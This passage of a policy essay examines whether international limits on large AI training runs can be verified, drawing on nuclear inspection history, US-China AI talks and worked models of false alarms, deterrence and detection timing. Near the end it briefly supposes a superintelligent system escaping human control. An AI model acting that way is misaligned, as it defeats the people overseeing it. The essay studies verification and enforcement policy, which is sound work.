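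Iraq is the clearest example of a declaration that was largely correct but seriously incomplete. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They found the declared nuclear material where it was supposed to be. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The RAND paper's AI equivalent is a hidden cluster inside a known data center. An AI agreement that let inspectors into one hall of a campus but not the next would leave the same gap.

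After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go anywhere. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site they had asked to enter, and within two weeks Iraq admitted to the program. Inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also begun a crash program to build a bomb from declared reactor fuel that was under inspection. It hoped to finish before anyone could respond. Counting the fuel every six months, even correctly, was therefore weak protection against a state trying to build a bomb quickly.

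Baker writes that Iraq's near-success drove governments to strengthen nuclear inspections. The main result was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including some research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see any building there at two hours' notice, and can usually reach other locations within a day. Baker finds that visits to suspect sites are much more frequent under the protocol because requesting one is politically much easier.

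South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a state cooperates. It announced its enrichment process in 1970, so the plant near Pretoria was no secret, but it was outside the NPT and did not let inspectors in. In 1977, Soviet and then American satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa went on to build six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993.

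By then, inspectors were already trying to establish whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium. They used the plant's operating records to calculate how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. The figures didn't match at first, but South Africa provided more records and made former staff available. In September 1993, the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of an incomplete inventory. An AI enforcer would have to do something similar for chips sold before an agreement, relying on purchase orders, repair logs and people who had worked in the data centers. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, while a state with something to hide would be less likely to open its archives.

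Iran's plants became known faster, and before they had produced enough material for a bomb. At the time, Iran's agreement did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, so the undeclared construction site at Natanz was not clearly a violation. Inspectors later discovered undeclared experiments with uranium, which clearly were violations. An AI agreement could avoid the six-month loophole by requiring states to declare a data center when construction starts.

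Inspectors also found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran in 2003, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples. AI chips leave no comparable residue, so delays in access matter more. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed disputes over access to last up to 24 days, on the theory that traces of uranium would remain. Inspectors looking for a covert AI project would probably need access within days or hours.

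American, British and French agencies found Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, without any right to inspect. Iran had followed the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 but stopped in February 2006. No centrifuges were running at the site when the three governments exposed it. Fordow had stayed secret from the public for two or three years, but that was not long enough for Iran to benefit from it. The same delay could be much more serious with AI, because frontier training usually takes months and an evader with enough chips could finish a model in that time.

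### Regimes with no known major failures

Baker's review found "zero known major failures" in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three groups of nuclear treaties: IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, inspections under three US-Soviet or US-Russian arms limitation treaties, and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. It found at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems detected all of them. Their weaker predecessors had some major failures. IAEA inspections that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons program involved ended or came to light before it had produced a weapon.

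The record includes only known attempts, so it would omit any violation that nobody discovered. There are also too few known attempts to establish a high detection probability. If there had been exactly three, a system that catches only half of all violations would still have had a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

The strongest inspection systems may also have good records partly because of which states accepted them. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to stay out or to leave. North Korea never accepted an Additional Protocol, and Iran left the stronger system before the world learned of Fordow, so Fordow does not count as a failure of that system.

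Still, the record is informative, because missed programs tend to come to light eventually, for example when a government falls, an official defects, or a new leader confesses. If a program missed by inspectors had a 5% chance each year of coming to light in some other way, there would be only a 28% chance that it was still unknown after 25 years. The Additional Protocol has existed for longer than that, so the absence of any such revelation is moderate evidence that inspectors have not missed much.

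Also, not every detected violation shows that inspections work. Baker's example is the development of a banned type of missile, presumably the cruise missile that the United States accused Russia of testing in 2014. Inspections under the treaty banning such missiles had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American intelligence found the missile without them. Baker's finding supports the combination of inspections and national intelligence, but gives little indication of how much each contributed.

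Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. The preparations include secure ways to inspect chips and an initial, incomplete inspection system that states could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, because states accepted inspections more readily after seeing that earlier ones did little harm.

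An AI agreement may not have time to add inspection rights later. The Additional Protocol came 27 years after the NPT entered into force in 1970. Better algorithms could make an AI agreement's compute thresholds obsolete within a few years, so the agreement would have to include the right to inspect undeclared sites almost from the start.

### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states rarely agree to such rights because it is hard to monitor a rival's compliance without also revealing things that would be useful in a conflict, such as where the rival's forces are and how weak they are. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. They argue that there is often no such level, and they find this pattern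 in the interwar arms competition, the Cold War and Iraq after 1991.

Iraq's fears had some basis. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A government aware of such reports will suspect that inspectors looking for AI chips are also identifying targets for attack.

How much an AI inspection would expose depends on what it checks. According to the RAND paper, declaring which data centers a state owns is less sensitive than declaring what they are computing, because a declaration of the computations would include model weights and algorithms, which are directly useful to a competitor. States have shared comparable locations before. Baker points out that nearly all states told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations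 of their nuclear weapon bases. Those two countries could retaliate if attacked, though, and a weaker state that feared a strike on its data centers would risk more by publishing a list of them.

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is managed access, which the Additional Protocol allows. The inspected state may cover equipment, remove documents or restrict where inspectors walk, provided that the inspectors can still check what they came to check. This suits the search for hidden clusters because an inspector can tell whether a building contains thousands of AI chips without logging in to a computer. It works less well in a military data center with a legitimate cluster, where inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

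The RAND paper recommends privacy-preserving checks. One version uses a hardware feature called Confidential Computing. Both sides first examine the program that will run the check. They then give it data, such as one side's model and the other's test questions, encrypted so that only that program can read it on specified hardware. The hardware runs the program without showing either side the other's data, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from the approved program. Another version uses a small cluster of chips that both sides physically guard. The cluster can take in a large amount of information but releases little more than a verdict on compliance.

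The UK AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The pilot was a much easier setting than an agreement between rivals, because the participants were not trying to deceive each other. According to the RAND paper, hackers could likely break current versions, and states could probably get around checks based on chips or attached devices until much more research is done. A Chinese inspector would also have reason to distrust security features designed by an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

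These techniques reduce the trade-off only at declared sites, where both sides know which chips to check. For hidden clusters, access to people is often the most useful kind, but it is hard to limit what they reveal. An engineer who knows about a covert project may also know legitimate military secrets. The RAND paper suggests narrowly defined whistleblower programs that keep reports confidential, but a suspicious government could still see them as a way to recruit spies. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner than the technical checks, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

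The trade-off also makes refusals harder to interpret. A state might keep inspectors out of a building to hide illegal AI chips or to protect submarine plans. If both are plausible, a refusal is weaker evidence of a covert AI project than it first appears. Managed access helps here as well, because a state that refuses even a short visit with everything covered has fewer innocent explanations.

### Access under threat

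The MIRI researcher thinks that states would accept far more intrusive inspections if their leaders believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Members of an agreement would then spend billions of dollars on improving verification, and add more invasive measures if the existing ones were not convincing. They would tell other countries to accept monitoring or face almost any measure needed to stop them, including the destruction of their AI infrastructure. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint", referring to the seriousness of the threat, not to literal guns.

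Under the ultimatum, the suspected state has to show that it has no covert project, and the enforcer no longer has to find one. The state can't prove this with certainty, and the enforcer decides how much proof is enough. A state with no covert project could open every building on a list and still fail to satisfy an enforcer that suspected a building off the list. Iraq was close to this position in 2002 and 2003.

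Threats are better at getting inspectors into sites than at getting a government to cooperate. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors with broad powers uncovered the enrichment program within months, but the IAEA did not report that it had a coherent picture of the whole program until 1997. Many of the documents it needed emerged only after the official who had run Iraq's weapons programs defected in 1995. In South Africa, which had a smaller program and a government that wanted to help, inspectors took about two years to put together a comparable picture. The inspectors in Iraq left in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes began.

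Carrying out a threat can also destroy the access it was meant to secure. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants. After Israel and the United States bombed them, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify where the country's most highly enriched uranium was. An enforcer that bombs a data center would likewise destroy some chips and lose track of the rest.

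Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is worst in these conditions, because a state that expects an attack has the most to fear from revealing its sites. The MIRI researcher's argument is stronger for states that share the fear of superintelligence. They would want their rivals inspected and could accept inspections at home in return, so the threat of attack would play only a small part. No state has imposed inspections of this kind on a nuclear power.

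### What the United States and China have agreed

As of late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had any right to inspect the other's data centers. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reported that they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November.

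The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and Bessent mentioned no way to verify it.

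The meeting in Shenzhen was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue, which both sides had confirmed for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as upcoming.

The topics that officials and commentators had suggested for the November US-China AI dialogue did not include inspections. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed common definitions of serious risks, a wider international framework, and rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report. Even under such rules, an incident report would be a declaration, and the other side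 would have no way to check whether it was correct or complete.

Stronger inspection rights do not seem close. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Baker's history of nuclear inspections suggests that a modest arrangement could grow into a stronger one, but the strong nuclear systems grew out of earlier inspections, and AI has none to build on.

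Each country therefore depends on observation from outside. The United States can use the sales records of American chip companies, but these may soon cover a smaller share of China's chips. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under license, because it was trying to build its own chips. If it succeeds, a growing share of the chips an American enforcer would have to trace will come from factories that American inspectors have no right to enter.

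## How much error an enforcer can accept

Observation from outside raises many suspicions but proves little. A warehouse that gives off heat all winter could hold AI chips or a commercial bakery, and a gap in a chip inventory could come from smuggling or a clerk's mistake. An enforcer can therefore miss a covert project or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't exist. The earlier formula for residual risk left out false alarms, which usually increase as an enforcer tries harder not to miss anything.

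### Why most alarms are false

Suppose analysts flag every building with more than 20 megawatts of unexplained power use, enough for about 13,000 H100s. Lowering the limit to 5 megawatts would catch projects a quarter of that size, but it would also flag many more factories. A better sensor can reduce both missed projects and false alarms, but with any given sensor the enforcer can only reduce one by accepting more of the other. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), likewise argues that a state that insists on catching even minor treaty violations has to watch more closely, which inevitably raises the rate of false alarms.

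The rarity of covert projects makes this worse. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate sites hides a project, and a test has a 95% chance of flagging that site and a 5% chance of flagging each innocent one. The test will probably flag the project, but it will also flag about 50 innocent sites, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

A second test of the same accuracy would help, but the enforcer has to decide what to do when the tests disagree. The table assumes the tests' errors are independent.

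| When the enforcer raises an alarm | Chance of flagging the project | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 95% | 50 | 1.9% |
| Either of two tests is positive | 99.8% | 97 | 1.0% |
| Both of two tests are positive | 90% | 2.5 | 27% |
| All of three tests are positive | 86% | 0.1 | 87% |

When inspections are scarce, false alarms can cause an enforcer to miss a covert project. Even an enforcer that mainly fears missing one may therefore do better to require two tests to agree than to act on either. Suppose it may inspect 20 sites, and an inspection always shows whether the project is there. If it relies on one test, it has about 51 flagged sites to choose from and a 37% chance of finding the project. If it acts on either of two tests, the chance falls to about 20%. If it visits only the sites that both tests flag, it will usually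 have three or four to visit and a 90% chance of finding the project.

In practice the tests would share some errors. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so a power survey and a thermal satellite would probably both wrongly flag it. The enforcer gains more from a second test of a different kind, such as a check of what equipment the owner has bought.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

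Inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment program for about nine years before 1991. Twelve years later, governments made the opposite mistake about the same country.

UN inspectors under Hans Blix returned to Iraq in November 2002. On February 14, 2003, Blix told the Security Council that after more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, they had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). But an Iraqi document suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, according to the United Nations text of the speech. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the missing weapons existed, but did not rule it out. An enforcer whose chip inventory was short by 30,000 H100e would face much the same uncertainty.

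The same day, the White House press secretary said the report's bottom line was that "the world has no confidence that Saddam Hussein has disarmed," according to the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003), a set of briefing excerpts. Blix had not found weapons, but the same inspections could still leave the White House unconvinced. Suppose the inspections had a 50% chance of finding an existing weapons program. After they found nothing, someone who had put the probability of a program at 90% would still put it at 82%, while someone who had started at 20% would now be at 11%.

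The two sides also used different evidence. In Al-Bab's copy of the speech, Blix acknowledges that many governments' intelligence services were convinced the weapons existed, but says inspectors could report only on evidence they could examine and present publicly. The United States led an invasion the following month. In June, Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of resumed weapons programs before the war, and repeated that this did not prove there were none (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

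The forces occupying Iraq did not find the weapons either, which undercut the core rationale for the war, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that the American intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. The commission also found that analysts had skewed their work "by requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD," in a finding reproduced by OnTheIssues (2005).

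No government could have met that requirement. SIPRI had described a similar attitude among some American critics of arms control, whose motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The sentence is true by definition, so no inspection could count against it. An enforcer of AI nonproliferation that took this view would treat each search that found nothing as evidence of skillful concealment, and its estimate of the danger would never fall.

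### The detection probability that deters

An enforcer does not have to find covert projects if it can persuade states not to start them. Let G be what an evader gains if its project stays hidden, and L what it loses if the enforcer discovers the project, both compared with complying. If the detection probability is d, the evader can expect

(1 − d)G − dL

from cheating. Complying is the better choice when this is negative, which is the case when

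d > G / (G + L)

If an evader would gain as much from an undetected project as it would lose by being caught, the enforcer needs a detection probability above 50% to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the enforcer needs more than 90%. Five independent channels, each with a 10% chance per year of detecting a project, would have a 79% chance of revealing it within three years. That would deter an evader whose gain was less than about 3.9 times its loss. If there were a 20% chance that all five channels shared a blind spot, they would deter only an evader whose gain was less than about 1.7 times its loss.

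The required probability of detection approaches 100% as the prize grows. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may value it at a hundred times any sanction. It may also fear that a rival is already cheating, which makes compliance less attractive and raises G further. But a covert project might fail even if it stays hidden. If the evader gives it only a one-in-ten chance of success, a prize worth nine times the loss from being caught counts for only 0.9 times that loss, and the required probability falls from 90% to about 47%. Anything that makes hidden projects slow or unreliable therefore improves deterrence, even if it doesn't improve detection.

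Heavier penalties raise L only if the evader expects to suffer them. The table compares a penalty that the evader considers certain with one that it thinks has only a one-in-three chance of being imposed. In both cases, discovery ends the project.

| Gain compared with loss | Detection needed if the penalty is certain | Detection needed if the evader expects it one time in three |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 25% |
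| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times | 90% | 96% |
| 99 times | 99% | 99.7% |

The most severe threats are often the least believable, because carrying them out would also badly hurt the enforcer. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers might deter less than a threat to suspend trade that everyone believes the enforcer would carry out. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) made the related point that even perfect verification of a ban on nuclear weapons would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the ban.

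The evader also decides whether to cheat based on how likely it thinks detection is, and it may be wrong. According to SIPRI's study, uncertainty about an opponent's monitoring can discourage cheating. But the study also quotes Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator of the SALT II missile treaty, who suspected that American monitoring was better than the Soviets thought and that they would worry more about cheating if they knew more about that monitoring. Secrecy helps an enforcer whose methods are weak, but one with strong methods may gain from revealing some of them.

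### Alarms that do not reliably mean cheating

So far, detection has meant that the enforcer knows it has found a covert project. A critic can object that the enforcer will usually have only an alarm, and that deterrence weakens if most alarms are false. The covert adversary model is open to the same objection because it assumes that a single detection defeats the evader.

An enforcer that has investigated fifty false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Suppose an evader would gain as much from succeeding as it would lose from being caught, and a monitoring system flags 95% of covert projects. Deterrence then fails if the enforcer acts on fewer than about 53% of the correct alarms. In that case, an evader would not need to avoid every sensor, as long as its project looked no more suspicious than the usual false alarms.

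Punishing on every alarm does not solve the problem, because complying states would also suffer. If a complying state has a probability f of receiving the same penalty by mistake, the condition for deterrence becomes

d > (G + fL) / (G + L)

With equal gain and loss and a 20% chance of mistaken punishment, the required detection probability rises from 50% to 60%. A large country with hundreds of candidate sites would have a false alarm somewhere almost every year. If every false alarm brought the full penalty, f would be close to 1, and no detection probability could deter the country, because compliance would not protect it.

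The objection is therefore strong if the enforcer can't gather more evidence after an alarm, as would often be the case without inspection rights, but much weaker if an alarm leads to a prompt inspection. Inspectors who walk into a warehouse can usually tell whether it holds 10,000 AI chips, so a screening test can still start a reliable process even if 98% of its alarms are false. The evader then has to consider the probability that the whole process ends in a correct finding. Even an inspection might not settle the matter at a declared data center, where inspectors would have to determine what legitimate chips are computing.

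### Three inspections or seven

Someone still has to decide what probability of detection is good enough. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events. In 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three visits a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer the next year and then revived it.

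By the end of 1962, the Americans had reduced their demand to between eight and ten inspections, and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its offer in return. But Khrushchev thought he was already accepting an American proposal. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, traces this belief to informal talks without an interpreter, from which the Soviets understood that the American negotiator would accept two to four inspections. The negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten. In February 1963, the United States lowered its demand to seven. SIPRI reports that the Americans also had an undisclosed fallback of six.

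American officials disagreed among themselves. *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a meeting with Kennedy. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would give a high enough probability of preventing a significant test. CIA director John McCone objected that the Soviets could carry out a useful series of tests without danger of detection.

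Suppose five of the 60 events were secret tests, and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Seven visits would give them a 47% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 23% chance. According to SIPRI, a government might demand a 90% chance of detecting a violation, or it might consider a 30% chance enough to deter one. In this example, the 90% standard requires 22 visits a year and the 30% standard only four. The five tests are an assumption, and inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events rather than random ones, but the example shows that the same seismic data could support very different quotas.

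The Americans said the number of inspections was a technical question, and the Soviets called it political. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sides with the Soviets, arguing that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Khrushchev thought more than three inspections amounted to spying. In April 1963, the West reportedly offered 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. The treaty that the three countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not the underground tests that needed inspections.

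*The politics of verification* (Gallagher, 1999) examines test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that compromises and coalitions within and between governments determined how much verification was enough. In Daley's summary of the book, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within that range. They can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, a large underground cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters emphasized the difficulty and the risk of discovery.

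An article with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993), argues more harshly that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties as a fatal flaw, and that the main obstacle was that several US administrations were unwilling to restrict testing. That was probably true of some officials, but McCone stated his doubts in a secret memorandum, where he had no public to persuade. Demands for better verification can come from sincere doubt or from opposition to the agreement itself, and an outsider often can't tell which.

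### Can anyone verify limits on AI?

Daley expects similar disputes over AI and thinks they could be self-reinforcing. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare and monitor any training run above a certain size. A state that fears espionage would restrict what the monitors could see, leaving doubts about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement in the other state would use those doubts to demand more assurance, which would take more intrusive monitoring and so increase the fear of espionage. Coe and Vaynman had already described the trade-off between reassurance and exposure. Daley adds that each side's response to it can make the other side's problem worse.

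Better AI could speed up this cycle. Software that can detect an illegal training run in records of chip use might also reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. A state would also have to worry about what future systems could extract from data it had already handed over.

History supports Daley only in part. The United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven during the test-ban talks, and SIPRI reports that better satellites and other remote monitoring later made on-site inspections less important. Demands rose again in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration changed the standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification. SIPRI concludes that political relations change attitudes to verification more easily than verification improves political relations. Daley's cycle is therefore a serious risk between hostile states, but it can also reverse.

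Daley suggests two ways to slow it. Monitoring systems could reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state complied, and keep records that let the state check what the monitors had collected. The parties could also test claimed methods of evasion together, so that nobody could block an agreement with an untested hypothetical. Daley admits that it is still conjecture that the monitoring proposal would work against a hostile state.

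Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are far more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the NIPP paper that calls capping AI a category error, they consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime." Their main technical reason is that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to sign an agreement in order to cheat, while American law would hold the United States to its terms. Instead of an agreement, they would deny China and its allies chips, manufacturing equipment and other inputs.

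Their technical argument is convincing against rules on how people use a model but much weaker against limits on large training runs, which require thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. They call hardware the most visible of the inputs they want to control and would extend export controls to chips that buyers already have. To enforce such controls, the United States would have to track many of the same chips that an AI agreement would count. If nobody can track chips well enough for an agreement, export controls will leak too. But export controls can work with more leakage than an agreement can, because they can slow a rival down without stopping every project.

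Their best historical example concerns enforcement more than detection. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the political will to respond. In the deterrence condition, d was high and L was close to zero. Inspectors would not have solved that problem, and an AI agreement could fail in the same way.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position, that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on its verifiability. Much also depends on the standard of verification. American negotiators in the 1970s considered a treaty adequately verifiable if the United States would detect any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. They did not try to prove that the Soviets had never cheated. Defense Secretary Harold Brown argued that this standard put the Soviets in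 a "double bind," because small violations would not be worth the risk and the United States would detect large ones.

The double bind works for AI only if every project large enough to be dangerous is also too large to hide. Present estimates of hidden chips do not support this, since they all exceed the 8,000 or so H100s of the earlier example. An evader with that many chips could be dangerous and still stay hidden, unless staff gave the project away or it had to divide the chips among too many sites. Better inventories would reduce the number of chips an evader could hide, but it would also need fewer chips if algorithms improved.

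AI may also help the evader more than the enforcer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that detect such efforts. In their simulations, AI widens the range of cases in which detection is uncertain. This result depends on their assumption that AI steadily improves the technologies for building weapons while detection improves in occasional steps, which may not hold for AI projects.

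The claim that nobody can verify limits on AI is too broad, because verifying limits on very large training runs looks feasible, though imperfect. The limit of 16 H100e that MIRI proposes would be much harder to verify against a determined state, and rules on use may be close to unverifiable.

### Fatal and repairable misses

How much error an enforcer can accept depends on the consequences of missing a violation. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* argues that, under the traditional American standard of timely detection, the margin for error in nuclear nonproliferation has to be quite small. The margin could be larger during the Cold War because each superpower already had so many weapons that a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance.

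SIPRI gives the extreme example of a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives that counted verification as adequate if it could detect secret production above 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. An evader could stay below that limit and still make enough material for about 1,000 weapons a year. This might have been militarily tolerable between two states with huge arsenals, but Brown observed that a president who accepted it would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. A covert AI project with 0.25% of the world's computing power also sounds small, but it would have 500,000 H100e.

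A miss is fatal if the enforcer can no longer stop the project or contain what it has built. Otherwise, the miss is repairable. Suppose an enforcer has a 20% chance of missing a project and a 90% chance of repairing the damage from a miss. The chance of irreversible failure is then 2%. If the enforcer could not repair any damage, it would need a 98% chance of detection to get the same result. Premise 2 of the objection, that one missed project is enough for failure, therefore holds fully only if misses are fatal.

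A fatal miss also changes how the enforcer should treat weak evidence. Let q be the probability that an alarm is right, M the harm from ignoring a real project, and F the harm from acting against an innocent site. Acting is the better choice when qM exceeds (1 − q)F, which means when

q > F / (F + M)

If the two harms are equal, the enforcer should act only when an alarm is more likely right than wrong. If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the enforcer should act on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being right. In the example with 1,000 sites, it would act against all 51 flagged sites, even though at least 50 of them are probably innocent.

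Whether this is reasonable depends on the action. If the enforcer sends inspectors, F is perhaps a few days of disruption and some exposed secrets, so even a 1% suspicion can justify a visit. If it bombs the sites, F includes dead staff, the end of the agreement and possibly war with a nuclear power, and M might no longer be 99 times as large. An enforcer that considers any miss fatal and has no mild way to investigate must choose between attacking innocent sites and ignoring a real danger. Inspection rights therefore reduce the harm from false alarms as well as raising the probability of detection.

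AI agreements could fall on either side of this line. Under Plan A, licensed developers would keep advancing with far more computing power than a covert project, so they might be able to contain what it produced. Under a long halt, nobody else would be advancing, so a project that went undetected for many years could overtake everyone. If the main danger is that a superintelligent system escapes human control, failing to detect a project could be fatal even to an enforcer that was well ahead. In every case, the enforcer must also find the project early enough to respond.

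States can misjudge which kind of miss they face. SIPRI recounts that in 1976, the US arms control agency defended the Biological Weapons Convention, which had almost no verification, by arguing that these weapons were of doubtful use and would not affect the military balance. A few years later, amid reports of violations, Vice President George Bush complained that the treaty lacked effective verification and enforcement. States could likewise accept weak checks on small AI clusters while the clusters are harmless, then struggle to negotiate stronger ones after an advance in algorithms has made them dangerous.

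## Whether the objection reverses the comparison with military dominance

Missing a covert AI project defeats enforcement only if the project becomes dangerous before the enforcer can stop it. Premise 4 of the objection, that a hidden project can reach a dangerous capability, is therefore partly a claim about speed. Premise 5, that military dominance requires less searching than denial, depends on how hard hidden data centers are to find compared with hidden missiles. The objection reverses the comparison between denial and dominance only if both premises hold and a longer lead would help the enforcer.

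### Whether the enforcer can act in time

Denial works against a covert project if

time the project needs > time until detection + time to respond

Suppose the enforcer has a 4% chance of detecting the project each month and needs six months to respond, which includes confirming what the project is, deciding what to do and stopping the work. If the project needs 36 months to become dangerous, the enforcer has to find it within the first 30, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.96^30, or about 71%. If the project needs only 12 months, the enforcer has to find it within the first six, and the chance drops to about 22%.

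A 4% monthly chance is about 39% per year, close to the combined chance from the five channels in the earlier example. The table shows the probability of stopping the project in time if the enforcer searches better or responds faster.

| Time the project needs | 4% a month, six months to respond | 8% a month, six months to respond | 4% a month, three months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 39% | 31% |
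| 3 years | 71% | 92% | 74% |
| 5 years | 89% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 years | 99% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A faster response matters mainly against fast projects. If a project needs less than six months and the response takes six, the enforcer is too late even if it finds the project on the first day. These figures also assume that the search can work at all. If there is a 20% chance that a shared blind spot makes it fail, the 71% falls to about 56%.

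A lead helps the enforcer because it adds to the time the evader needs. Suppose the dangerous level is the one the enforcer's own systems have reached, the evader is eight months behind, and a hidden project advances at a tenth of the speed of an open one. The evader would need 80 months, and an enforcer with a 4% monthly chance of detection would have about a 95% chance of stopping it in time. If the hidden project advanced at half the speed of an open one, it would need only 16 months, and the enforcer's chance would fall to about a third. To get back to 95%, the enforcer would need a lead of 40 months. The lead that denial requires therefore depends heavily on how much concealment slows a project.

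### How much concealment slows a project

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. Yet it puts the time a covert project would need at more than a decade, even though companies had nearly finished the work. The covert project is so much slower because it has only about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, told Rodriguez and Cox that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

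It is uncertain how much having fewer chips would slow a project. If speed were proportional to computing power, a project with a thirtieth of the chips would take thirty times as long. If speed grew only with the square root of computing power, because good ideas and skilled staff also matter, it would take about five and a half times as long. The table applies both assumptions and gives the probability that an enforcer with a 4% monthly chance of detection and a six-month response stops the project in time.

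| Work left when the agreement begins | Speed proportional to computing power | Speed grows with its square root |
|---|---|---|
| One year at full speed | 30 years (over 99.9%) | 5.5 years (91%) |
| Three months at full speed | 7.5 years (97%) | 16 months (34%) |

For an agreement that begins a year before the danger, the estimate of more than a decade lies between the two assumptions. An agreement that begins later is much less safe. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of Plan A's authors likewise writes that covert projects are much more worrying if the plan starts deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are already speeding up AI research. The scenario starts about a year before AI automates coding, and the author would prefer to start well before that.

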